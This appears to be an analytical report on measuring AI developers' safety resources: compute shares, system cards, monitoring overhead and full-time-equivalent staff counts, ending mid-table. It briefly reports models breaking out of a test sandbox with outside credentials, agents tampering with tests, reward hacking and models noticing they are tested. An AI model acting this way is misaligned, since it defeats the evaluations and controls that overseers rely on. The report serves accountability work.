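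AI Futures Project would allow some redactions and start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum to perhaps 25% if the arrangement produced useful safety work without too much capability progress. Publication seems a good way to check a developer's classification, but it can't readily replace that classification, at least while developers aren't required to publish.

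### The narrow and broad measures

An assessor can count dual-purpose projects separately instead of classifying each one as either safety or capability work. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of research compute in a quarter, of which 60 serve only safety, 90 serve both safety and capability, and 850 serve only capability. A narrow measure of safety compute would count 60 units, while a broad measure would include the dual-purpose work and count 150.

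| Rule | Safety units | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 60 | 6% |
| Even split of dual-purpose work | 60 + 45 = 105 | 10.5% |
| Broad measure | 60 + 90 = 150 | 15% |

All three rules are cases of one formula:

safety share = (60 + *w* × 90) / 1,000

Here *w* is the fraction of dual-purpose work the assessor credits to safety. It is 0 for the narrow measure, 0.5 for the even split and 1 for the broad measure. The even split is a convenient compromise with no basis in the developer's records. If the developer would have run 70 of the 90 units anyway for commercial reasons, the counterfactual test would credit only the other 20, and the share would be 8%.

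The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that if a company spent 25% of its compute on published safety research, the side benefits for capability would equal the benefit of spending another 5% on capability directly, a ratio of one to five. An assessor shouldn't reuse this figure, because it is an assumption about a future policy, but it illustrates how far a plausible ratio can be from an even split.

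Publishing the whole range also makes some kinds of manipulation easier to see. If the developer relabels 50 units of ordinary capability work as dual-purpose, the broad measure rises from 15% to 20%, but the narrow measure stays at 6%. If it instead replaces 30 units of pure safety research with dual-purpose work, the broad measure stays at 15%, while the narrow one falls to 3%. Someone who saw only one of the two figures would miss one of these changes.

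A developer that publishes a single figure has usually already chosen a rule for what counts as safety work. For instance, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Its figure therefore reflects a fairly narrow definition of safety work.

The 1,000 units cover research only. Filters on customers' traffic use serving compute, so an assessor should put them in a separate category, as Dean and Larsen do in their sample disclosure.

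### How much credit dual-purpose work deserves

Some people think dual-purpose work is the most valuable safety work a developer does. A method that improves the product will reach every user, and the developer will keep paying for it when money is short, whereas a separate research programme may produce papers that no product team reads. A company that sells coding agents, for example, has strong commercial reasons to fix reward hacking, and the fix may also help prevent much more dangerous behaviour in later models. A developer judged only on work done purely for safety would have a reason to prefer safety research with no practical use.

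The opposing argument is that almost any improvement could pass as safety work. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes in medical advice and understands better what its users mean, so a developer could describe its largest training run as safety work. Such improvements may also hasten other dangers. Better human feedback makes a model less likely to learn the wrong goals, but it also makes the model more profitable, which can speed up the race to build the next one. A model that follows instructions faithfully will also follow a criminal's instructions, unless the developer adds safeguards.

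Both sides have a point, partly because they are addressing different questions. Dual-purpose work may well reduce more harm per unit of compute than anything in the narrow measure. But an assessor wants to know what the developer devotes to safety beyond what the market would have paid for, and on that question the sceptics are more convincing. The narrow measure is therefore safer for comparing developers' priorities, even though it will undervalue some good work.

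Dual-purpose work still belongs in the broad measure if the developer can show a specific connection to safety. A sensible rule is that before the work begins, the developer must state which harm it expects to reduce and how it will measure the reduction. A project to cut the rate at which agents tamper with their tests would qualify, but a project to make the model generally smarter would not, even if the smarter model later tampered less.

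The developer should publish both ends of the range, this rule, the threshold it used for effects on capability, and a few of the borderline projects on each side. In the invented example, it would report a safety share of 6% to 15% of research compute. If it later changes the rule, it should recalculate the earlier figures too. Otherwise, switching from the narrow measure to the even split would raise the reported share from 6% to 10.5% with no change in how the compute was used.

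## What disclosures about a single model or product can show

Most of what developers publish about their safety work covers one model at a time. These disclosures can show how carefully a developer tested that model, and sometimes that it tested too little. They are weak evidence of how much the whole company devotes to safety, because they rarely include the cost of the tests and because the figures for different products overlap.

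### What system cards report about resources

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for others. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs worked with specialists in language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. If ten people worked the full 16 hours, the exercise took 160 person-hours, or about four weeks of one person's work.

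Anthropic ran a larger version for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, again with a limit of 16 hours. The participants therefore spent at most 512 hours in total, about a quarter of a full-time year. Neither total includes time spent designing and grading the exercises.

Counts of test sessions are harder to convert into resources. Anthropic had other AI models probe the behaviour of Claude Opus 5, released in July, in roughly 3,200 sessions. According to MINT Research's summary of the system card, the sessions came from about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios. Writing those scenarios took someone's time, but readers can't tell from the count when they were written or for which model. They also can't tell how much compute a session used.

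The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 could break into a simulated company network, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Anthropic charges customers $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes, so the maximum of a billion tokens across all ten attempts would cost roughly $5,000 to $25,000. A result that matters a great deal for safety may therefore need very little compute.

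An outside tester named on a card can also have done only a modest amount of work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 using five tasks and 10 business days of access. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra comes closer to disclosing compute but gives no figure. OpenAI monitors all external traffic in which the model uses tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". It estimated that a similar internal system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, but applying that figure to customers' traffic would be a guess.

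Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information" about the model, and the company has published separate reports on severe risks. In the report for Gemini 3 Pro, it bases its scenarios for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts. It gives no quantities for these inputs, and an assessor who read only the model card would not learn what they were.

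The main things missing from these disclosures are staff time, total compute and the cost of shared tools. The Mythos 5.1 card has chapters on cybersecurity, alignment, model welfare and many other topics, but none on what the testing cost. The omission may be innocent, since a team that maintains tests for every model has little reason to record its hours separately for each one.

### Why the figures do not add up to a company total

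Developers build a test once and use it on many models. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and the model could solve most of them only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The article gives comparable figures for four other Claude models, from 3.3% for Opus 5.5 to 39% for Mythos 5.

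Suppose that writing the scenarios took 90 units of work and running them on one model takes 2 (both figures are invented). Testing all five models would then take 90 + 5 × 2 = 100 units. If Anthropic included the writing in every model's figure, the five figures would add up to 5 × 92 = 460. If it reported only the work of each run, they would add up to 10 and leave out the writing.

Some of the shared work also began years before the model's release. One test of Mythos 5.1, which was released in September 2026, compares the model's skill at designing RNA sequences with that of 57 people, whom the company Dyno Therapeutics has evaluated since 2018. It would be unreasonable to attribute all of that effort to Mythos 5.1.

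A single round of tests may also cover several products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable is available to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply for access. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to a joint system card.

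The table shows what happens if an assessor credits each product with all the work that protects it. The units are invented.

| Work | Fable | Mythos | Claude Security | Work actually done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the underlying model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Filters for the general public | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Vetting organisations that apply | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 105 | 100 | 135 |

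Each product's total fairly measures how much work protects its users. But the three totals add up to 335 units, about two and a half times the work actually done. The assessor could avoid the double counting by assigning the tests of the underlying model to Mythos alone, but Fable, which anyone can use, would then seem to have received only 30 units.

Testing of older models also helps protect Fable's users. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer it if it is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it is about biology. Those models were tested months earlier, and that testing is not part of the 5.2 release.

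Developers reuse conclusions as well as tests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied partly on the earlier assessment of Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz thought it made sense to judge the new model against Mythos 5 in this way, as long as a lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. OpenAI's *Safety* page similarly lists the card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra.

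The length of a card is a poor guide to the effort behind it. A short addendum may rest on months of earlier testing, and much of a long card may be old text. Mowshowitz, for example, found no meaningful differences between the Mythos 5.2 card's account of training and the accounts in previous cards.

Finally, because safety resources can be moved between products, extra work on one may mean less work on another. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic for the first time had its own STEM Fellows help with red teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to misuse it to find its weaknesses. The fellows tried to use the model to design a biological agent capable of mass harm. This added people to the testing of Mythos 5.1, but if they would otherwise have tested another model, Anthropic's total safety effort did not grow.

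### Whether the developer tested this model enough

Product-level figures are much better evidence about the product itself. A good first check is whether the developer tested the version it released. Epoch AI found that some early tests of Claude Mythos Preview used an internal version that was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking skill. The version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was much stronger, so anyone relying on the early results would have underestimated it.

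For Mythos 5.1, participants in the biology exercises generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, which Anthropic considered representative. Removing the safeguards makes sense because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Using an earlier version is harder to justify unless the final version also goes through the most important tests. Anthropic did run its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final version.

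The time available for testing also matters, but cards often make it hard to work out. ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar games, ran Opus 5 at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. OpenAI executives told Fortune (2025) that selected customers had access to GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release, but those customers were helping to test the model's performance, so an assessor shouldn't count those weeks as safety testing.

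More sessions add little when a test has stopped being informative. Anthropic called one Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive, from a test of running online influence campaigns. The test appeared saturated, meaning models already score too high for it to distinguish between them, and it used simulated people as targets. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA past screening, because it doubts the scores show whether the designs would work.

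In an outside review of the biological-risk judgement for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and expand the exercises that involve people. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the more serious biological threshold dated from May 2026. Counting the tests would not have shown their age, since Anthropic could run the same ones on every new model.

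Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that the Claude 5.2 models remark more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Running the same tests for more hours would not solve that problem.

### Faster releases and minor products

Comparing successive releases can show whether a developer puts less effort into testing as releases come faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9. The 5.1 models followed after 84 days and the 5.2 models after another 69. Yet the biology exercise grew from about 160 participant-hours to as many as 512, so Anthropic did not cut this part of its testing to save time. This is only one exercise, and its tasks changed between releases. An assessor should make the same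 comparison for other work that needs many staff hours, because cutting it would save a hurried developer the most time.

Disclosures about minor products can reveal neglect that would not be visible in a company total. In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. An AI governance expert quoted in the article was also concerned about missing results for fine-tuned models, which developers train further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. These can behave very differently from the original models.

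Developers have a reasonable argument for testing some models less. Anthropic may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when the model doesn't advance the frontier and the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Using scarce expert time elsewhere may make everyone safer. But the argument depends on the model being weaker in the ways that matter, which the developer should show with cheaper tests. A developer that had trained a model specifically for cybersecurity couldn't use this argument to skip the hacking tests.

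A missing model card does not prove that the developer did no testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without one. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but until the report appeared, outsiders had only that statement as evidence of the testing.

### What transparency indexes ask

Transparency indexes might seem to offer the company-wide view that system cards lack. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. A few concern resources, including the compute used to train a model, the cost of building it and how compute was divided among the teams involved. Knowing how compute was divided could be very useful to someone assessing safety resources.

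Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 developers, only seven of which submitted a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Developers that submitted reports did not necessarily answer every question, and training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about.

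Each report also covers one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4, so even a complete set of answers would describe the resources behind only that model. Comparisons over time also need care, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them stricter.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a wider company safety scorecard, compares the tests that seven developers published for their flagship models. It lists more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. The difference is some evidence of how much care each developer took with its release, but a count of evaluations gives a multiple-choice test that takes few resources the same weight as a long trial with experts.

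### When a product figure should change the view of the company

Before counting a thin card against a developer, an assessor should check whether another document fills the gap. Anthropic, for example, regularly publishes risk reports that cover all its models, and outsiders sometimes publish assessments of the whole company, though neither kind of document is a safety budget. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so even an assessment with unusually good access may leave readers with little to check.

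Without further information, a weak figure for the safety resources devoted to a flagship model should lower the assessor's view of the company. A developer has the most reason to test its flagship well, so its other models have probably received no more attention. A weak figure for a minor product should count against the company if the product is itself dangerous or if the neglect continues over several releases.

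A strong safety figure for one model should raise an assessor's estimate of the company's total safety resources only if there is separate evidence that the total grew. The 512 hours of biology exercises for Mythos 5.2 are a good sign for that release, but they are not by themselves a reason to raise an estimate of Anthropic's overall safety effort. If Anthropic released a much more capable successor without such an exercise or a replacement for it, that would be a reason to think worse of the company.

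## Measuring the share of compute

Developers have better records of compute than of any other safety resource. The software that assigns jobs to chips has to track which chips each job uses and for how long, so much of the evidence for a company-wide safety share already exists. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

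In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that each company turn these records into a compute allocation disclosure, a regular public report on the share of its compute that goes to each kind of work. They want to slow AI development by limiting the compute used to make models more capable, but measuring safety resources requires almost the same records. They published the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

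### From a log of jobs to a published figure

The developer starts by logging every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip type, chip-hours and dates. Dean and Larsen distinguish four kinds of job and ask for extra information about each.

| Kind of job | Extra information in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and data, and links to any agents or jobs that started it or that it started |
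| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, amount of text, and whether the text later goes into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal account, model, amount of text, whether the text goes into training, and links to research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and links to the jobs it monitors |

The log also keeps transcripts of what the models read and wrote, except where the developer has agreed not to retain them.

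Links between jobs and the projects they came from matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a model lies under pressure, the agent might launch forty small training jobs. These look like ordinary training, so whoever sorts the log will probably count them as capability work unless they can trace them back to the safety project. The sorter can also use the links to spot an agent that is officially working on safety but spends most of its chip time improving the next model.

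Next, the developer converts the hours used on different chips into H100-equivalent hours. Epoch AI also used H100 equivalents in May 2026, when it estimated the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s. In the invented log below, a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | New | 20,000 | 2.5 | 50,000 |
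| Experiments on training methods | H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Testing models for deception | H100 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Answering customers | New | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| Filtering customers' requests | H100 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Idle | H100 | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 55,000 | | 100,000 |

The first three jobs are research. Without the conversion, safety would take 5,000 of 35,000 research chip-hours, or 14%. After the conversion, it takes 5,000 of 65,000, or just under 8%. The 14% figure is too high because the safety team in this example uses older chips, which provide much less computing power per hour.

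The developer then classifies the jobs. Dean and Larsen would use a mixture of AI and human judgement, presumably because a large developer runs too many jobs for people to read about each one. Their mock-up of a log includes a research job of 12,400 chip-hours whose files are named for evaluations and reinforcement learning. The job could be a test for dangerous behaviour or a way to measure and improve a model's programming skill. The file names don't show which, so whoever classifies the job needs to know what the project was for and what happened to its results.

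For an assessment of safety resources, the developer should label dual-purpose jobs separately. Dean and Larsen would put them under capabilities, but a separate label lets assessors calculate both the narrow and the broad measure from the same log.

Idle compute includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. A developer can estimate it by subtracting the logged hours from the hours its chips could have run. Any job missing from the log will be counted as idle time, so an unusually high idle figure is a reason to ask questions.

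Finally, the developer publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen would include the method, the chip conversion ratios, the random sample of projects, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also like the developer to use a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

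Penalties would give the chief executive and the board a reason to check the figures themselves, though executives might still lie or staff might hide something from them. Dean and Larsen also worry that a company could drift into favourable classifications without anyone deciding to deceive. They recommend that each report state that the company is not moving capability work to outside compute or misclassifying it.

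### An example of a finished disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two breakdowns of a hypothetical company's compute. The first shows the company putting most of its compute into capability research, and the second shows it after moving much of that compute elsewhere.

| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
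| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The 1% follows from the other figures. One caption treats the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is separate.)

The "other research" row covers all research with minimal effects on capability, which may include some ordinary product work. Any safety research that also makes models more capable is counted in the 64% instead. The row could therefore be higher or lower than a reasonable estimate of the share used for safety research.

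The two columns also show how much the choice of denominator matters. Other research rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, slightly less than threefold, but from about 6% (4 out of 68) to 37% (11 out of 30) of research compute. Most of the second increase comes from cutting capability research, which may well make the world safer but doesn't give safety researchers any more chips than the 11% in the table.

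### Anthropic's measurement of July 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of the work Anthropic counted.

Anthropic calls its estimate conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Soni also reports that Anthropic counts ties between safety and capability as capability work, which is one reason to accept that description. But Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter. If a project mainly served safety and helped capability a little, they would count it as capability work, while Anthropic could still count it as safety. The 6% may therefore be slightly above the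 narrow measure, though well below the broad one if Anthropic does a lot of dual-purpose work.

Anthropic published a second figure of about 12%, and news reports disagree about what it means. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, research driven by AI made up 12% of the company's research compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Soni, Business Today and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describe the 12% as the safety share within the research that AI carries out.

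The third reading is almost certainly right. Ghaffary's range fits it too, although "safety monitoring" is too narrow a name for alignment and interpretability research. The percentages also apply only to research compute, not to all of Anthropic's compute. Only EconoTimes treats the 12% as the size of AI-driven research, in an article published more than five weeks after the figures.

On this reading the two percentages overlap, so nobody should add them together. They also limit how much research compute the AI-driven part could have used. If *f* is the AI-driven fraction of research compute and *s* is the safety share in the rest, then

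12% × *f* + *s* × (1 − *f*) = 6%

Safety work's share of the research compute that wasn't AI-driven would be 4% if a quarter of all research compute was AI-driven, and zero if half was. AI-driven research therefore can't have used much more than half of the total, allowing for rounding. One possible explanation for its higher safety share is that agents are well suited to small experiments on how models behave, while people still direct the largest training runs.

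The 6% is the best public figure of its kind, but it covers one week. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that month, so the week may have included an unusual amount of testing before or after a release. Anthropic also expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate to slow down. Because the figure covers one company, it can't show whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

Anthropic also did the classification itself. This matters more than the short period, because readers can't tell from the headline figure how many borderline decisions went into it.

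Some valuable safety research also needs very little compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. This was serious work on a central safety question, although the result did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in practice, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

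Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, an $18,000 project equals about 14 seconds of spending. A hundred such projects would barely change the share of compute that goes to safety, but one wasteful safety experiment on a very large model could raise it noticeably. A low share is therefore weaker evidence of neglect if the developer employs many safety researchers whose work needs little compute.

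### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic's 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. Its financial statements suggest that research took about 66% of its compute costs over half a year. Multiplying the two gives a safety share of all compute:

6% × 66% = 3.96%, or about 4%

This conversion is rough because it combines a weekly share of chip time with a half-year share of cost. Research may have used more or less than its usual share of the chips that week. The result would be 3.3% if it used 55% and 4.5% if it used 75%.

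Research's share of compute cost can also differ from its share of chip time. Suppose research uses 60 H100-equivalent hours at $2 each, and serving customers uses 40 at $1.50. Research then accounts for $120 of the $180 spent, or 67% of the cost, but only 60% of the chip time. If safety work uses 6% of research chip time, it uses 3.6% of the total, but a calculation based on the cost share would give 4%. The cost share could instead lead to an underestimate if the developer used expensive short-term compute mainly for customers.

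The 4% also leaves out the filters and monitors that run on customers' traffic. If they used another 2% of all compute (an invented figure), the total would be 6%. Anthropic reported the same number for research, but it has a different meaning. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research and reused customer traffic add up to 66%, which can similarly be confused with Anthropic's 66% share of research costs. The example's 66% is an invented share of capability work, and the match may be a coincidence.

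Both denominators are useful because a developer decides how much compute to give researchers, and then how much of that goes to safety. If Anthropic doubled the compute it used for customers and kept research compute the same, safety would still take 6% of research compute, but its share of all compute would fall from about 4% to 3%. Safety researchers would have as much compute as before, but the company's products would have grown faster than its safety research, which matters if larger products also create more risk.

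### OpenAI's figure for monitoring

The 20% that OpenAI gave in August 2026 is the ratio of monitoring compute to the compute used by the monitored work, so it is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

The share of all compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much work the monitoring system covers. The table starts from a hypothetical developer that uses 100 units of compute before it adds any monitoring.

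| Work covered by monitoring | Compute for monitoring | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 unit | 1.0% |
| 20 units | 4 units | 3.8% |
| 40 units | 8 units | 7.4% |

All three developers could truthfully announce a 20% overhead. An assessor who compared that figure with Anthropic's 6% couldn't tell which company devotes more compute to safety. Adding a 20% overhead to a research share would also be a mistake, because they are percentages of different totals. Even after converting both to units of compute, the assessor would have to check that the research total didn't already include the monitoring.

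The overhead is some evidence of a developer's priorities, because a developer that uses 20% more compute to monitor its riskiest work could have used those chips for more of that work. But it could keep the ratio at 20% and reduce its total monitoring by covering fewer agents, so any report of the ratio should also state how many agents are covered.

### Choices that move the result

Two honest developers with the same safety programme can publish different shares if they count compute differently. This would matter more if a rule depended on the share, because developers would then have a reason to pick the most favourable method. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, and either policy would create that incentive.

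The chip conversion ratio is one of the easiest figures to adjust. In the invented log above, the safety share of research compute was 7.7% when a new chip counted as 2.5 H100s. The share would be 9.1% if the chip counted as 2 and 6.7% if it counted as 3. Any of these ratios might be defensible. A chip that trains models quickly may have a smaller advantage when running models to answer questions, because that work often depends on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Since many safety tests consist of asking models questions, a ratio based on training speed can misstate the compute they use. If developers publish their ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, readers can redo the calculation with different ones.

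Idle chips usually make less difference, except when a developer is growing quickly. In the same log, safety research takes 5% of all compute if the total includes idle time and 5.3% if it doesn't. If a new data centre adds 30,000 idle hours before any work starts there, the share with idle time included falls to 3.8%, even though the safety team's work hasn't changed. This is another reason to divide by the compute the developer used and report idle time separately. Chips reserved for the safety team should also count only when they are used, because otherwise a developer could raise its share by reserving chips and leaving them idle.

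Compute used for internal agents is harder to classify. Business Today reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitoring system checks every action before it happens, and another reviews the agents' activity afterwards. The two systems covered more than a billion decisions that month. Counting this monitoring as safety work, or excluding it, can reverse the trend in safety's measured share of compute.

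Suppose agents use 20 units of research compute, their monitors use 4, safety research uses 6 and other research uses 70. The developer then doubles the agents and their monitors and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After doubling the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 100 | 124 |
| Safety share without monitoring | 6% | 4.8% |
| Safety share with monitoring | 10% | 11.3% |

Safety's share of compute has fallen by one measure and risen by the other, which is why monitoring should be listed separately. The compute that agents themselves use should be counted under the projects they work on, so that an agent running safety experiments counts as safety research.

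The choice of week can matter even more. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems. It also paused its largest planned training run and used smaller training jobs and tests to check its safeguards. Safety's share of compute during those two weeks would probably have looked excellent, partly because of real safety work and partly just because less training was running.

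In the invented log, suppose the developer finishes training its next model and switches the new chips to serving customers. Research compute drops from 65,000 to 15,000 hours a week. The safety team still uses 5,000, so its share rises from 7.7% to 33%. Over a month with three training weeks and one week without training, safety uses 20,000 of 210,000 research hours, or 9.5%. Averaging the four weekly percentages would give 14%, because the week without training would count as much as each training week. A developer should therefore add up the hours for the whole period before dividing.

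Real training runs may cause smaller swings than this, at least at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could supply about 200 million H100-hours a week. If research took 66% of that, it would get about 132 million.

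A run of that size would use around 5% of research compute if it lasted ten weeks. If its chips then went to customers, a safety share of 6% would rise only to about 6.3%. If the run took two weeks instead, it would use about a quarter of research compute, and moving its chips to customers afterwards would raise the share to about 8%. In either case, the share would hardly change if the chips went straight to other capability experiments.

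These estimates don't apply to every developer. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the competitors' runs may be larger. A smaller developer would also see bigger swings, because one run would take up a larger share of its chips. In either case, a single week is too short a period to measure. Figures for a full quarter, broken down by week, would show the average and whether a pause or a large run explains an unusual week.

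## Counting the people who work on safety

Some valuable safety research uses little compute but a lot of skilled people's time, so an assessor should count people as well as compute. A headcount of the developer's safety teams is the simplest measure, but it counts someone who spends one day a week on safety the same as someone who works on it full time. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) correct for this. One FTE is one person's full working time over a period, or the same amount of time split among several people.

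### From a headcount to full-time equivalents

National statistical offices have long had to count research staff, and most follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). It defines FTEs as the hours people actually spent on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours they would conventionally work in that period. For example, an employee who spends 40% of their time on research for half a year counts as 0.2 FTE. An assessor can use the same rule for safety work:

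FTEs = full-time safety staff + (safety hours of everyone else / hours in a standard working year)

Suppose two developers each have 100 people on their safety teams, and a standard year is 1,800 hours. All the figures are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team, all their time on safety | 30 people | 80 people |
| Safety team, half their time | 50 people | 20 people |
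| Safety team, a quarter of their time | 20 people | 0 |
| Other teams, a quarter of their time | 0 | 200 people |
| Safety hours of part-time contributors | 54,000 | 108,000 |
| FTEs | 30 + 30 = 60 | 80 + 60 = 140 |

Developer A's safety teams also do a lot of product work, while developer B has product engineers who spend part of their time building filters and monitors. Under the OECD's rules, the number of FTEs can't exceed the headcount. Developer B complies, because 300 people contribute to its 140 FTEs. Nobody can count as more than one FTE either, so a developer can't raise its total by having researchers work 70-hour weeks.

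Very small contributions can distort the headcount. If 500 employees each spent two days trying to break a new model, they would add 500 to the headcount but only about 5 FTEs. The OECD advises checking whether anyone who contributes less than 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year, makes a significant difference. Anyone left out of the FTEs should also be left out of the headcount.

Support staff count if they directly serve the work. An accountant who works only for one research team counts, but the company's general accounting department does not. By the same rule, a project manager for the red team would count as safety staff and a company-wide recruiter would not.

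Team lists are the easiest source and are enough for a headcount on a fixed date, which the OECD prefers. To calculate FTEs, an assessor also needs time records or a survey that asks staff how they divided their time. Universities commonly use such surveys. Staff may exaggerate their safety work if they know the company will publish the result, so the assessor should compare their answers with the compute log. If a researcher reports spending 80% of their time on safety but mostly launches capability experiments, the assessor should ask them why.

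### What the main developers have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* asks companies for the approximate number of full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and research engineers on teams that focus mainly on technical safety research. None of the leading Western developers gave a number. The survey also asks companies to count each person once, under their primary team, so the question comes closer to measuring headcount than FTEs. For example, developers A and B would both answer 100 if all their safety staff were technical.

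The most recent answers are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Developer | Technical safety FTEs | Other information in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No number | Two leaders and eight subteams or projects |
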